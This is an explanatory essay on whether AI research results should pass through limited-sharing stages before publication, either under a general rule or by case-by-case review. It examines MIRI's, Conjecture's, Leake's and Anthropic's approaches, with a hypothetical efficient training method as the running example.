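# Limited-sharing stages for AI research: a general rule or a judgement on each result before publication

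## What a limited-sharing stage is

A limited-sharing stage is a period in which a new research result is available only to a chosen group, with some rule for when the period ends. The group may be a few colleagues, a review panel, a government office or several hundred vetted outsiders. Proposals for such a stage in AI research start from a worry about capabilities, the things an AI system can do, such as finding software flaws or speeding up AI research. Publication makes a new capability available to everyone, including people who would misuse it. Writers on the subject call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

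People who favour limited-sharing stages disagree about how widely to apply them. Under a general rule, every result in the field goes through such a stage. The alternative is case-by-case judgement, in which someone assesses each result first and limits its sharing only if the assessment calls for it.

A hypothetical laboratory finds a training method that reaches the same performance as the usual one with a third of the computing power. It has a paper describing the method, the code that runs it, the weights of a model trained with it, and notes on its experiments, including the variations that failed. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has them can run and alter the model.) The method doesn't explain how to build a weapon, and it would help a university group with a small budget. But anyone who learns it can get three times as much training out of the same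 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit such research on the grounds that efficiency gains advance capabilities even when the amount of computing stays fixed.

### How it differs from its neighbours

The laboratory could decide never to publish, but that would be permanent secrecy, which has no rule for ending. The line between permanent secrecy and a limited-sharing stage is not always clear. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, explains in its material on publication norms that under the American "born secret" policy for nuclear weapons, information is classified from the start and is released, if at all, only after a formal evaluation.

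In a limited-sharing stage, a laboratory shows a result to a limited audience before publication, and that audience can use the time to check the result or prepare for its effects. An embargo is a fixed delay before publication and doesn't require an audience. A laboratory could embargo a paper for six months and show it to nobody. An embargo date may still set when a limited-sharing stage ends.

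Staged release means releasing weaker versions, or giving small groups access, before full release. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) defines it more narrowly, as releasing a smaller model first and larger ones only if the developer sees no meaningful misuse. OpenAI did roughly this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The blog post *Staged release* notes that the term has since become vaguer, because many companies now let customers use a model over the internet without handing over its weights. It can mean starting with a weaker version, fewer users or fewer functions. Only the restriction to fewer users is plainly a limited-sharing stage. Staged release also suits things that can be made in different sizes, such as models. The invented laboratory could release a small model trained with its method, but the method itself is an algorithmic insight, an idea about how to build or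 train AI that a person can remember and retell, and a reader who understands it has all of it.

Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. Whoever finds a flaw in a program tells those who can fix it before telling the public, usually with a deadline for the fix. The Partnership on AI doubts that the practice carries over easily to AI, because it is often unclear whom to tell. Microsoft can repair Windows, but realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, which no company can fix. The practice fits a cheaper training method even less well, since there is no flaw to repair.

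### Openness as the default, and the first doubts

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, has a strong norm of open publication. According to CNAS (2019), an American think tank, the field's early leaders created the norm so that others could evaluate each advance and the whole field could build on it. Researchers have defended it since. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that put its articles behind a paywall, and conferences that demand code and datasets. The digital-rights group EFF argues that an open research culture also gives private laboratories a social reason to publish material they would otherwise keep proprietary.

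The norm of open sharing has grown stronger at the main conferences. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to analyse 56,800 papers from five of them. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The rise began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so formal requirements cannot explain all of it. Sharing seems to make results easier to confirm, though the evidence comes from tiny samples. In the earlier replication attempts on which Coakley and colleagues base their estimates, six of the seven papers with code and data held up (86%), compared with five of the fifteen with data alone (33%).

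Companies have been moving the other way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, recorded an overall decline. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that, among models that anyone can download, the share of downloads going to those with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis covered 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars, and found that over half had never led a scientific paper. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the preprint, adds that the count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many such companies prefer. A general rule would therefore change university practice a great deal, but it would change much less at the companies with the strongest models unless it also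 required them to show their results to somebody.

Public doubts about full openness date from about 2016, when the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that complete secrecy and complete openness both looked bad. She added that the options did not lie on a single axis, since people could judge papers, data and code separately. The debate intensified after a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full GPT-2 model turned it into a dispute. Researchers' own principles were also in tension. Whittlestone and Ovadya found that one principle in the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI favours restricting dissemination when dangerous misuse is likely, while another supports keeping AI research open to all.

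A month after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner where groups of them acted as an imaginary company's review panel. Each group had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough consisting of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that in a follow-up survey of 20 researchers, significant groups favoured each of three approaches: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed that any restrictions should follow a common standard across the field.

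Twenty researchers is a small sample, but a larger survey that autumn found the same mixture. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, received responses from 524 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, 17% of those they contacted. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review, which the question described as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing. That is much milder than withholding anything. Most respondents (84%) said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Under those preferences, the invented laboratory would share the description of its method and decide for itself whether to release the weights, although it is the description that would let everyone else train more cheaply.

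### The choices inside a stage

Setting up a limited-sharing stage means deciding which results enter it, what kinds of information it holds, who may see the results, how long the stage lasts and what ends it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) set out options for most of these decisions in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. The paper is mainly about computer-generated or altered audio, video, images and text, but they meant many of their considerations to apply to machine learning generally. They wanted to move beyond a simple choice between releasing and not releasing, which they thought polarised the debate.

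| Dimension | Option | What can vary, or how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Fully runnable system | How powerful it is |
| Content | Modifiable system | How far users can change it |
| Content | Source code | Which version |
| Content | Training data | How much of it |
| Content | Trained models | Strength, ease of further training, data needed |
| Content | Paper or concept | Level of detail |
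| Content | Ideas for harmful uses | Level of detail |
| Timing | Immediate release | No wait |
| Timing | Timed release | A set date, leaving time to reduce harms |
| Timing | Periodic evaluation | A fresh look at the risk at set intervals, such as every two months |
| Timing | Evented release | A wait for an outside event, such as another group replicating the work |
| Timing | Staged release | Stronger systems in succession, on a schedule or after outside events |
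| Distribution | Public access | How much publicity it gets |
| Distribution | Ask for access | Approval of each request, perhaps with conditions on use |
| Distribution | Release safety levels | Audited people or organisations may see everything at their level |
| Distribution | Access communities | Research groups build trusted circles with shared repositories |

The timing options differ most in whether the stage is sure to end. A set date guarantees an end, but under periodic evaluation the reviewers can extend the stage at every meeting, and under evented release the event may never come. The Partnership on AI also lists delayed release, in which researchers wait until they are satisfied that protective measures are in place. This can also last indefinitely, and it is hard to say what measure would be enough for a training method. Researchers who wait also risk losing credit to a rival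 who publishes first. The Partnership suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the paper, so they can later prove that they already had it.

Limited sharing requires someone to vet the people who ask for access, and Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers doing this with hasty web searches. Closed publication also favours large institutions, a problem Lawfare credits OpenAI with easing in 2019 by sharing with trusted participants. Some finished models are now shared in a similar way. In June 2026 the US government was to approve access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a staff memo quoted in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, as Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reported. A company that runs a model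 on its own computers can cut off a customer, whereas the invented laboratory cannot take its method back from someone who has read the paper.

The menu leaves open which results should enter a stage. Ovadya and Whittlestone assign that to a "release rubric", a set of guidelines for choosing among the options, which they assume someone will apply to each case. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, asked for similar guidelines for her field: criteria for publishing, people to consult, and a way to choose the few people who may see a dangerous result. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work this out alone.

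### Two rules and the ground between them

For AI research as a whole, should every result pass through a limited-sharing stage, or should someone judge each result on its own? What should that judgement be based on? Which kinds of information should it cover: papers, code, weights, data, notes?

A general rule and case-by-case judgement are more alike than they look. Assessing a result before publication means holding it until the assessment is finished, so case-by-case judgement already imposes a short wait on everything. Ovadya and Whittlestone quote Google's stated practice in 2019, which was to share research in general but review it for possible abuse first. The main difference is the default when reviewers are unsure about a result or never reach it. A general rule keeps the result within the limited group until the stage ends, while a case-by-case policy allows it to be published.

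Several workable policies fall between a general rule and a judgement on each result, including a general rule with exemptions. The Partnership on AI recommends a quick way to identify low-risk work so that it can go straight to publication while riskier work is reviewed more closely. Boards that review research on human subjects already sort proposals into exempt, expedited and full review. How well such a rule works depends largely on who writes the exemptions. For example, a list that exempted "efficiency improvements" would include the invented laboratory's method.

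Another form is a short delay for every paper, during which someone reviews the result. Each paper might wait thirty days and then appear unless a reviewer objects. A harmless paper would appear a month late. Someone would at least have the job of asking what the laboratory's cheaper training method makes possible, and an overworked panel could not block a paper by ignoring it, since the paper would appear once the thirty days were up.

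A general rule can also apply to one class of research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers ways to check compliance with an international halt to the most advanced AI development. One is compulsory pre-publication review of "controlled" research, which is permitted but monitored. The authorities would check whether each result had crossed into prohibited research. Scher leaves open where the boundaries of restricted research should be. Drawing them is the hard part of any such policy, because someone has to classify a result before anyone has reviewed it.

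A rule can also cover every project but require a separate judgement about who may see each one. The AI company Conjecture requires its staff to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. Under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, secret projects go only to selected individuals and private ones to selected groups, while staff may discuss public ones with anyone, at their discretion.

A commenter on Kosoy's post proposed a looser arrangement, in which researchers would publish borderline results without advertising them, or under a pseudonym, and rely on the large number of AI papers to keep them obscure. Another replied that software for comparing writing styles might one day identify the authors and draw attention to the papers they had hoped nobody would notice.

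## The argument for restricting everything first

The case for a general rule comes mostly from people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many of them expect AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, and they fear losing control of it if it arrives before anyone has solved alignment. To them, anything that speeds up AI in general is an information hazard, and that includes results from their own safety research. Their argument has four premises:

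1. Nobody can take back a published result, but its authors can publish a withheld one later.
2. Researchers judge the consequences of their own work badly, so a result that looks harmless to them may not be.
3. A laboratory that restricts only its dangerous results tells observers which ones those are.
4. A default of silence gives researchers time to think, and nobody has to go through the awkwardness of asking for it.

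If all four claims hold, researchers should at first share every result only within a limited group, and release it more widely only when someone decides that they may. The claims about signals and awkwardness support the broadest restriction, because they are reasons to restrict even a result that everyone rightly considers harmless.

### Objections and replies

Researchers can publish a withheld result later, but they can't take back a published one. The AI company Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything they make public will stay public, even if they later reclassify it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on alignment, relied on the same reasoning when it made most of its research private in 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that waiting let MIRI decide later which findings to develop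 and which groups to show them to. He expected its staff to make those decisions better with time.

But waiting can also do permanent damage, since a safety method that appears a year too late can't help the people who needed it. Soares conceded that the longer MIRI held a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. Defenders can answer that those holding a result can end the delay whenever they choose but can't undo publication. That only helps if someone keeps checking whether the delay is still worthwhile, and a default of silence doesn't require anyone to check.

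The claim about poor judgement rests on how hard it is to predict where an idea will lead. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds in place of single numbers. It makes results more trustworthy and doesn't speed anything up, so publishing it would be safe. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that MIRI could not tell in advance which. Careers in machine learning also depend on publishing, which gives researchers a reason to judge their own work safe.

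Authors can also be too cautious. MIRI worried at length about whether it was safe to release logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, although the theory involved no practical engineering. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, described the checking as paranoid. People far from the leading laboratories may also overrate how new their ideas are. The usual reply is that too much caution does less harm because a later decision can correct it. Also, when several groups hold the same result, the most optimistic group decides for all of them. But if authors are poor judges, that is a more direct argument for outside review than for restricting everything, and a case-by-case policy can include outside review too.

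Signalling is a better reason for a uniform rule. Suppose the laboratory with the cheaper training method publishes forty papers a year and conspicuously holds back one on efficiency. Machine learning researchers have more ideas than anyone can test, and competitors mostly lack knowledge of which ones work. When a respected laboratory withholds an idea, it gives them some of that knowledge. If it withholds every result for a while, they learn much less from the absence of any one.

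A laboratory that makes its decisions privately can avoid much of this, since outsiders rarely know which papers it considered and dropped. Privacy is harder for a journal, or for well-known scientists who suddenly go quiet on a subject, as American physicists did on nuclear fission during the Second World War. If the limited-sharing stage has an end, a general rule only delays the signal, which gives people time to prepare. Once most results come out on schedule, observers can see which ones are still withheld.

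The premise about time and awkwardness comes from experience inside research groups. According to Soares, many MIRI researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. He wanted researchers without "walls within their own heads". Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues first and worry about safety only before telling the world. One reader who replied to *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public for fear of prompting an attack.

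Conjecture wanted employees to need "zero social capital" to keep a secret. It thought that without a written policy, people would have to negotiate and justify each request for secrecy.

However, a person with many secrets has to watch every conversation with outsiders, and may find it simpler to stop having them. The evidence that people think more freely in closed groups is also weak, because it consists of researchers' own reports, with no comparison of what open and closed groups went on to produce. Defenders can reply that the freedom matters most at the start, when ideas are half-formed and outsiders would gain little from them. If so, the benefit depends on a long or open-ended period of secrecy, because researchers whose papers would appear automatically after thirty days might hold back much as they did before.

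### MIRI's policy and what became of it

Under the policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This was stricter than many review schemes, which allow publication if nobody finds a danger in the result, because even a harmless result would normally have stayed inside MIRI without a clear safety benefit. The policy also set no date for reconsidering withheld results, so it came close to permanent secrecy with exceptions.

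Soares gave two reasons besides danger, and both would apply even to completely safe research. He wrote that MIRI was in a hurry and could work faster if it spent less time explaining itself, and that most machine-learning researchers had no use for its half-finished theories. He compared the theories to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, whose readers would have done better to wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned hundreds of pages into a few equations. These reasons explain why MIRI preferred silence, but they do little to show that other laboratories should adopt it for the sake of safety.

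The costs that Soares listed were these:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Other researchers would progress more slowly without its insights.
- It would get less useful criticism from outside.
- Donors would have less to judge it by.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He thought MIRI would probably face the remaining drawbacks in full.

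According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data on its consequences. Readers responding to Bensinger were divided. One found the emphasis on undisturbed focus persuasive but thought the policy very bad for building the field. A doctoral student dreaded spending a dissertation on something MIRI had already worked out, and another reader noted that future recruits learn the subject from MIRI's published work.

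The policy had exceptions from early on. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI on the understanding that his research would remain public by default, and in 2020 he published an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) also describes public work on agent theory and reasoning under uncertainty. It warns that this work was unrepresentative, and that most of MIRI's work outside its main project was also closed by default.

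The main project, begun in 2017, sought new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align than those trained by the usual methods. By December 2020 Soares judged that it had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. The predicted difficulty in raising money had not yet appeared, as MIRI had received roughly $6.4 million in grants and donations that year and saw no need for a formal fundraiser.

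Secrecy continued in later work. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a team, mentored by Soares, that started with three people in September 2022 and grew to six. The team kept ideas even from other alignment researchers, on the theory that Soares's way of thinking might help with capabilities as well as alignment and could spread through the alignment community to OpenAI.

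Looking back, Kwa estimated a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful. He gave a useful idea a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if it talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these puts the danger of a useful idea spreading at roughly 2% to 7.5%. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples the danger. He called every figure very rough and found it hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters. He concluded that the team had lacked the evidence for so much secrecy and should have shared more.

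Soares answered that assigning some probability to having dangerous ideas was very different from being confident that any of them worked. He added that he had meant the team to follow the judgement of its leader, Vivek Hebbar, rather than his own about what to keep private. He admitted that perhaps not everyone had heard this. Some of the six may therefore have kept silent without knowing who could give them permission to speak.

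*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is an account by someone who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the policy, and who says they long avoided writing about it, largely out of fear. Elsewhere, a reader suggested that staff might have chosen silence because it was simpler than tracking what they could say, and a former researcher replied that the secrecy was compulsory.

In 2023, MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, after losing hope that technical work would succeed in time and finding the public more receptive than it had expected. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* also mentions plans to communicate research results better. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader complained that donors could not assess work they could not see. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the institute's reason for not publishing a full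 list of its outputs was not fear of speeding up AI. He thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

None of this shows that secrecy caused the failures, since speculative research often fails in the open too. But outsiders learned little from them. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some research areas, or how it turned out. Clark hoped the experiment would generate data, but it generated rather little, because the policy hid most of the results needed to judge it.

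### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture published a much more detailed system in July 2022. It covers only information that could speed up the arrival of very capable AI, not information that is merely embarrassing or commercially sensitive. When a project starts, its leader meets an "infohazard coordinator", who has access to every secret and private project. Connor Leahy, the head of the company, held this role, with three named successors. They discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should know, and then choose its level of secrecy.

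| Level | Who may know | What the company keeps in writing | How the project moves to the next level down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, inside or outside the company | Their names, and any details they may discuss more widely | Every member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | The groups, and any such details | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
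| Public | Anyone | No access list | No further step |

The default favours secrecy. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should also start as secret. A member who wants to add someone to a secret project first asks the project leader, then gives everyone already on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settles disputes and can veto even a unanimous choice. Members share information by word of mouth where possible, because written messages leave copies.

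Conjecture also lists what its staff should presume to be hazardous:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique that does so;
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the news that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose;
5. the news that it is interested in using one.

The hypothetical laboratory's code and method would be on this list from the first day. The last two items apply the argument about signals, since sharing them would show outsiders which published techniques the company thought worth trying. They also put employees in an odd position, because employees should answer honestly that a secrecy policy exists if asked directly, but the company advises them to avoid hinting at hazards in most conversations.

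Conjecture divides its own staff into small groups because a secret is less likely to be kept the more people know it. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* people keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95% and 4% when it is 90%. For ten people at 95%, it is about 60%. Real leaks are not independent, since one careless habit or unhappy team can affect several people at once, but the formula shows why a large "trusted group" may not keep secrets for long.

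Sharing research only within small groups also has drawbacks. Conjecture acknowledged that asking many people about one's work helps a great deal, and that most ideas are valuable mainly because they lead to other ideas. It also restricted whole projects instead of single insights, reasoning that people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. This hides more information than the danger requires, and a general rule would do so everywhere.

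The company also expected the work to take an emotional toll, because many employees were immigrants who socialized mostly with their colleagues. It considered adding a trusted friend to a project's list and giving them only a high-level idea of the work. Its policy was to fire anyone who leaked intentionally, including senior managers, but to be lenient about honest mistakes.

Conjecture adopted case-by-case judgement with a strong presumption of secrecy, plus outside approval before anything already restricted becomes public. An employee may openly discuss an idea that helps alignment if they see only a very small chance that it will advance capabilities, so the policy is not quite a general rule. Conjecture published it while still trying it out and recruiting the outside reviewers, so the document is better evidence of how to design such a system than of how well one works.

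### Leake's call for silence

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued for something closer to a general rule. Leake considered nearly all ideas about AI potentially "exfohazardous", meaning harmless to the person who knows them but dangerous once they spread. Leake therefore wanted researchers to discuss these ideas only in private with trusted colleagues, and to teach the public to reason better in the hope that some people would stop building dangerous systems.

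Leake argued that researchers must learn to align superintelligent AI before others learn to build it, so an idea does good only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities. Very few ideas do, in Leake's view, because far more people and money go into capabilities, and almost anything that helps one field helps the other. If people drawn to alignment also reason better than average, they need outside ideas less, and publication helps capabilities researchers most.

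Leake rejected the excuse that an idea was already public, because drawing attention to a half-known idea still spreads it. Leake also saw no suitable place to share research privately. He advised people to keep their ideas to themselves, and said that anyone who found this too hard could stop thinking about AI.

One reply to this argument compares the number of people working on capabilities and on safety. Suppose that ten people work on capabilities for every one on safety, and that all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities progress would speed up by only about 10%, so the accidental help from published safety work must be smaller still. If withholding results halved the speed of safety research, it would do far more harm than good. The calculation assumes that safety results are no more useful to capabilities than work aimed at capabilities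 directly.

Leake's counterexample was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers helped to develop it, and Leake credited it with turning OpenAI's text predictors into a useful product. The critic doubted that it had sped up progress so much. If a few results cause most of the harm, the average result is a poor guide to how harmful those few are, but that is also a reason to look for them before restricting what everyone publishes.

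Other critics disputed how dangerous ideas are. They said that useful capability ideas are hard to find, and that busy researchers ignore them unless they come with strong experimental evidence or a famous name. On that view, a speculative post does little harm, but a tested method such as the hypothetical laboratory's could do a lot. Another critic asked how newcomers could establish themselves if they published nothing.

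Leake conceded some points in the discussion. Leake said the aim was to make people weigh each publication, because many posted by default and overestimated the benefits. Leake also thought that research on what goals to give an AI, as opposed to how to instil them, tended to be good, though some of it could backfire. With those concessions, the proposal looks less like a general rule and more like individual judgement with a high bar for publishing.

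### Running a trusted group

A general rule needs a place to share restricted results. In September 2022, the pseudonymous author porby proposed a private hub for alignment research that was not obviously safe to publish, in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. Porby imagined an independent researcher who finds a trick that makes a small model outperform a much larger one. The trick might help with safety and would certainly help capabilities, but without trusted contacts in the field, the researcher has nobody to tell. Another imagined researcher works at a large company that has no interest in pursuing a safety-relevant finding but will not release it, because it might reveal future products.

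Anyone could submit material to the hub, from a question to a full paper with code and data, and could set minimum requirements for access. Reading it would be much harder, because each reader would need explicit approval and be bound by contract to confidentiality, and only a handful would see the most sensitive material. Permissions could not depend on rank alone, because a company might object to a competitor's employee of any rank seeing its work. Later employers might also worry that hiring a reader would create legal problems because of what that person had seen.

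Contributors without reading rights could not search the hub, so they could not find out that someone else had already done their experiment. Someone with reading rights would have to study the submissions, notice connections and guide contributors who lacked access. Porby hoped the alignment field was small enough to make this manageable.

Porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They generally thought the hub might be useful if many people used it, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had. Porby came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they would also publish openly. There were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of coordinating. Few people have both the knowledge and the trust the job requires, and most of them are busy with their own research. Someone would have to pay them to read other people's work instead.

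Another researcher preferred a single shared space, like a laboratory's internal chat and document store, where every member could read everything. That would remove most of the coordinator's work, but it would also expose each secret to the whole membership, where Conjecture's arithmetic applies. In the discussion of Leake's post, one critic argued that no private venue could work, because any community big enough to compete with the large laboratories would attract spies, and one divided tightly enough to stop them would lose the lively exchange it needed. The critic later softened this position and suggested tracking who opened each document and suspending access for people who read too many. Another reader in the discussion said of a similar proposal that a leaker could just take screenshots.

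Porby was planning for a tiny field, and only for the work in it that seemed risky. A general rule for all AI research would also send the harmless majority of papers through the same readers.

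## The argument for judging each result separately

Supporters of case-by-case judgement argue that most AI results endanger nobody and that reviewers can pick out the exceptions often enough. They add that delay does harm, to safety research as much as to anything else. They also expect that researchers would stop obeying a rule that visibly restricts harmless work, so it wouldn't stop the dangerous papers either.

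Much of the argument for judging each result separately depends on whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous one. If they can, a general rule delays thousands of papers to catch a few that reviewers would have stopped anyway. Otherwise, case-by-case review adds paperwork but still lets dangerous results be published, as full openness would.

### Who holds the position

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) intensified the debate about openness. The report drew on a workshop in Oxford with experts on subjects from AI safety to drones and counterterrorism. It suggested that others explore several ideas, including "pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern", which means assessing the risks of some kinds of results before publishing them. The report only proposed studying this idea, which covered only some areas of research.

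They also took a narrow view of risk, looking at people or organisations that deliberately use AI to undermine someone else's security. They set aside the danger that developers without bad intentions might race each other and neglect safety. The invented laboratory's cheaper training method would have concerned them if it helped an attacker. The case for a general rule rests mostly on the worry that the method speeds up everybody, and that worry was largely outside their subject.

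Several organisations say they judge each release separately. Google calls each review "content specific" in the 2019 policy that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote. EleutherAI, an open community that builds language models, has said that it never had a policy of releasing everything and tried to weigh each publication, though it found hazardous information hard to handle in a group that anyone could join. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends a sliding scale, with peer reviewers demanding more of papers they judge riskier.

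The AI company Anthropic takes a similar position, and its best-known statement of it is a reply on a web forum. Anthropic published an essay about its approach to safety on 8 March 2023, and a reader of the forum's copy asked how the company decided what to publish. Within about a week of the essay's publication, the Anthropic researcher Christopher Olah replied, "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish." He said that the company considered every release separately, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases.

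Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) shows that the default for publishing a result can depend on its subject. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research, including work that makes language models more efficient, because it does not want to speed up progress. Research in other areas isn't published automatically either, but only capabilities research is withheld by default. That default would cover the invented laboratory's method.

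The statement still seems to describe what Anthropic does. The essay was still on the company's website in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, online that June, mentions sharing only some of its findings on emerging risks. In November 2026 the company cut a large amount of evidence from an outside report on the speed of its research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish called this a tradeoff and said that Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

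Outsiders can do little to check how well the procedure works. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish. In a later discussion, an employee insisted that staff did use the procedure, and a sceptic replied that a company with a weak system could publish the same assurances. Conjecture, by contrast, published its own rules, partly to encourage accountability.

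### Finding the dangerous results

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI results are dangerous, and any count would depend on the definition of danger. Most papers at a machine learning conference would be of no use to an attacker, so they would not count if danger means only deliberate misuse. But a large share of ordinary papers would count if danger includes speeding up AI, because much of the field's work is making AI systems work better.

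Defenders of a general rule can also object while accepting that nearly every result is harmless on its own. In an online debate about safety research, one participant argued that almost no individual has a substantial effect on capabilities, but that publishing norms could. Suppose that a hundred papers each cut the cost of training by 1%. A reviewer could reasonably approve each one. If the savings compound, together they cut the cost by 63%, nearly as much as the invented laboratory's method does alone. Reviewers who look at one paper at a time will miss this unless someone keeps a running total.

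But a fixed delay for every paper would postpone that total without reducing it, because after the first few months papers would come out at the same rate as before. The objection therefore supports permanent secrecy or a limit on the research itself better than it supports a limited-sharing stage that ends on schedule.

It is less clear whether reviewers can recognise which individual results are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that the techniques behind recent progress were often general-purpose, and that a system able to recognise faces and navigate a space could guide an autonomous weapon. Much of the field could therefore be put to harmful use, so finding a harmful use for one technique doesn't show that it is unusually dangerous.

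The reader who questioned Anthropic gave a less obvious example. Anthropic publishes research on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, as safety work. A group at Stanford cited several of these results when it designed Hyena, a model architecture meant to rival the standard one while needing much less computing to train. The group wrote that progress in interpretability had made its work possible. A reviewer of the original papers would have had to foresee that studying existing models would help someone design a more efficient one. This is only one example, and researchers sometimes give generous credit to earlier work, but it suggests that safety research can advance capabilities in ways that aren't obvious from its subject.

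Ordinary peer review offers limited reassurance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that reviewers usually judge a paper on scientific merit alone. It cites a paper claiming to predict criminality from people's faces. The publisher, Springer, faced outside pressure to withdraw it. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing projects before they begin, as ethics boards do for research on human subjects. They admit that this is difficult for AI because much of the research develops general abilities that people can later use for many purposes.

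Reviewers could still catch many problems. They would easily spot the invented laboratory's method, since the saving in computing power is the paper's main result. They would probably miss the problem in the interpretability papers, but a general rule would also let those papers through if the limited-sharing stage ended on a set date and nobody had noticed the problem by then. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for problems, and a panel that must review every paper has less time for each one.

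### What delay costs

The first drawback of a general rule is that it would hinder replication. Other researchers can't repeat an experiment they haven't seen, and evidence from small samples by Coakley and colleagues suggests that shared code helps. A limited group can repeat some experiments, but it has fewer people and less reason to doubt a colleague's work. The loss is smaller than it would be in a fully open field, because researchers already often leave out the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication, as Whittlestone and Ovadya observe. A general rule could even encourage replication by requiring a successful one before the limited-sharing stage ends.

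The argument also applies to failed experiments. The Montreal institute wants conferences to allow extra pages for negative results and to index them, so that later researchers know what others have already tried. While the invented laboratory shares its notes on failures only within a small group, people elsewhere will spend money repeating the same experiments.

Errors may also survive longer. The Montreal institute warns that many weaknesses in AI systems may go undetected if outsiders cannot see the algorithms and how developers have implemented them. Its example from ordinary software is JBoss, a program on which other programs run. Dozens of products included JBoss without making this clear, often in a version with known flaws that nobody had fixed or could fix. Customers who didn't know they had it couldn't protect themselves.

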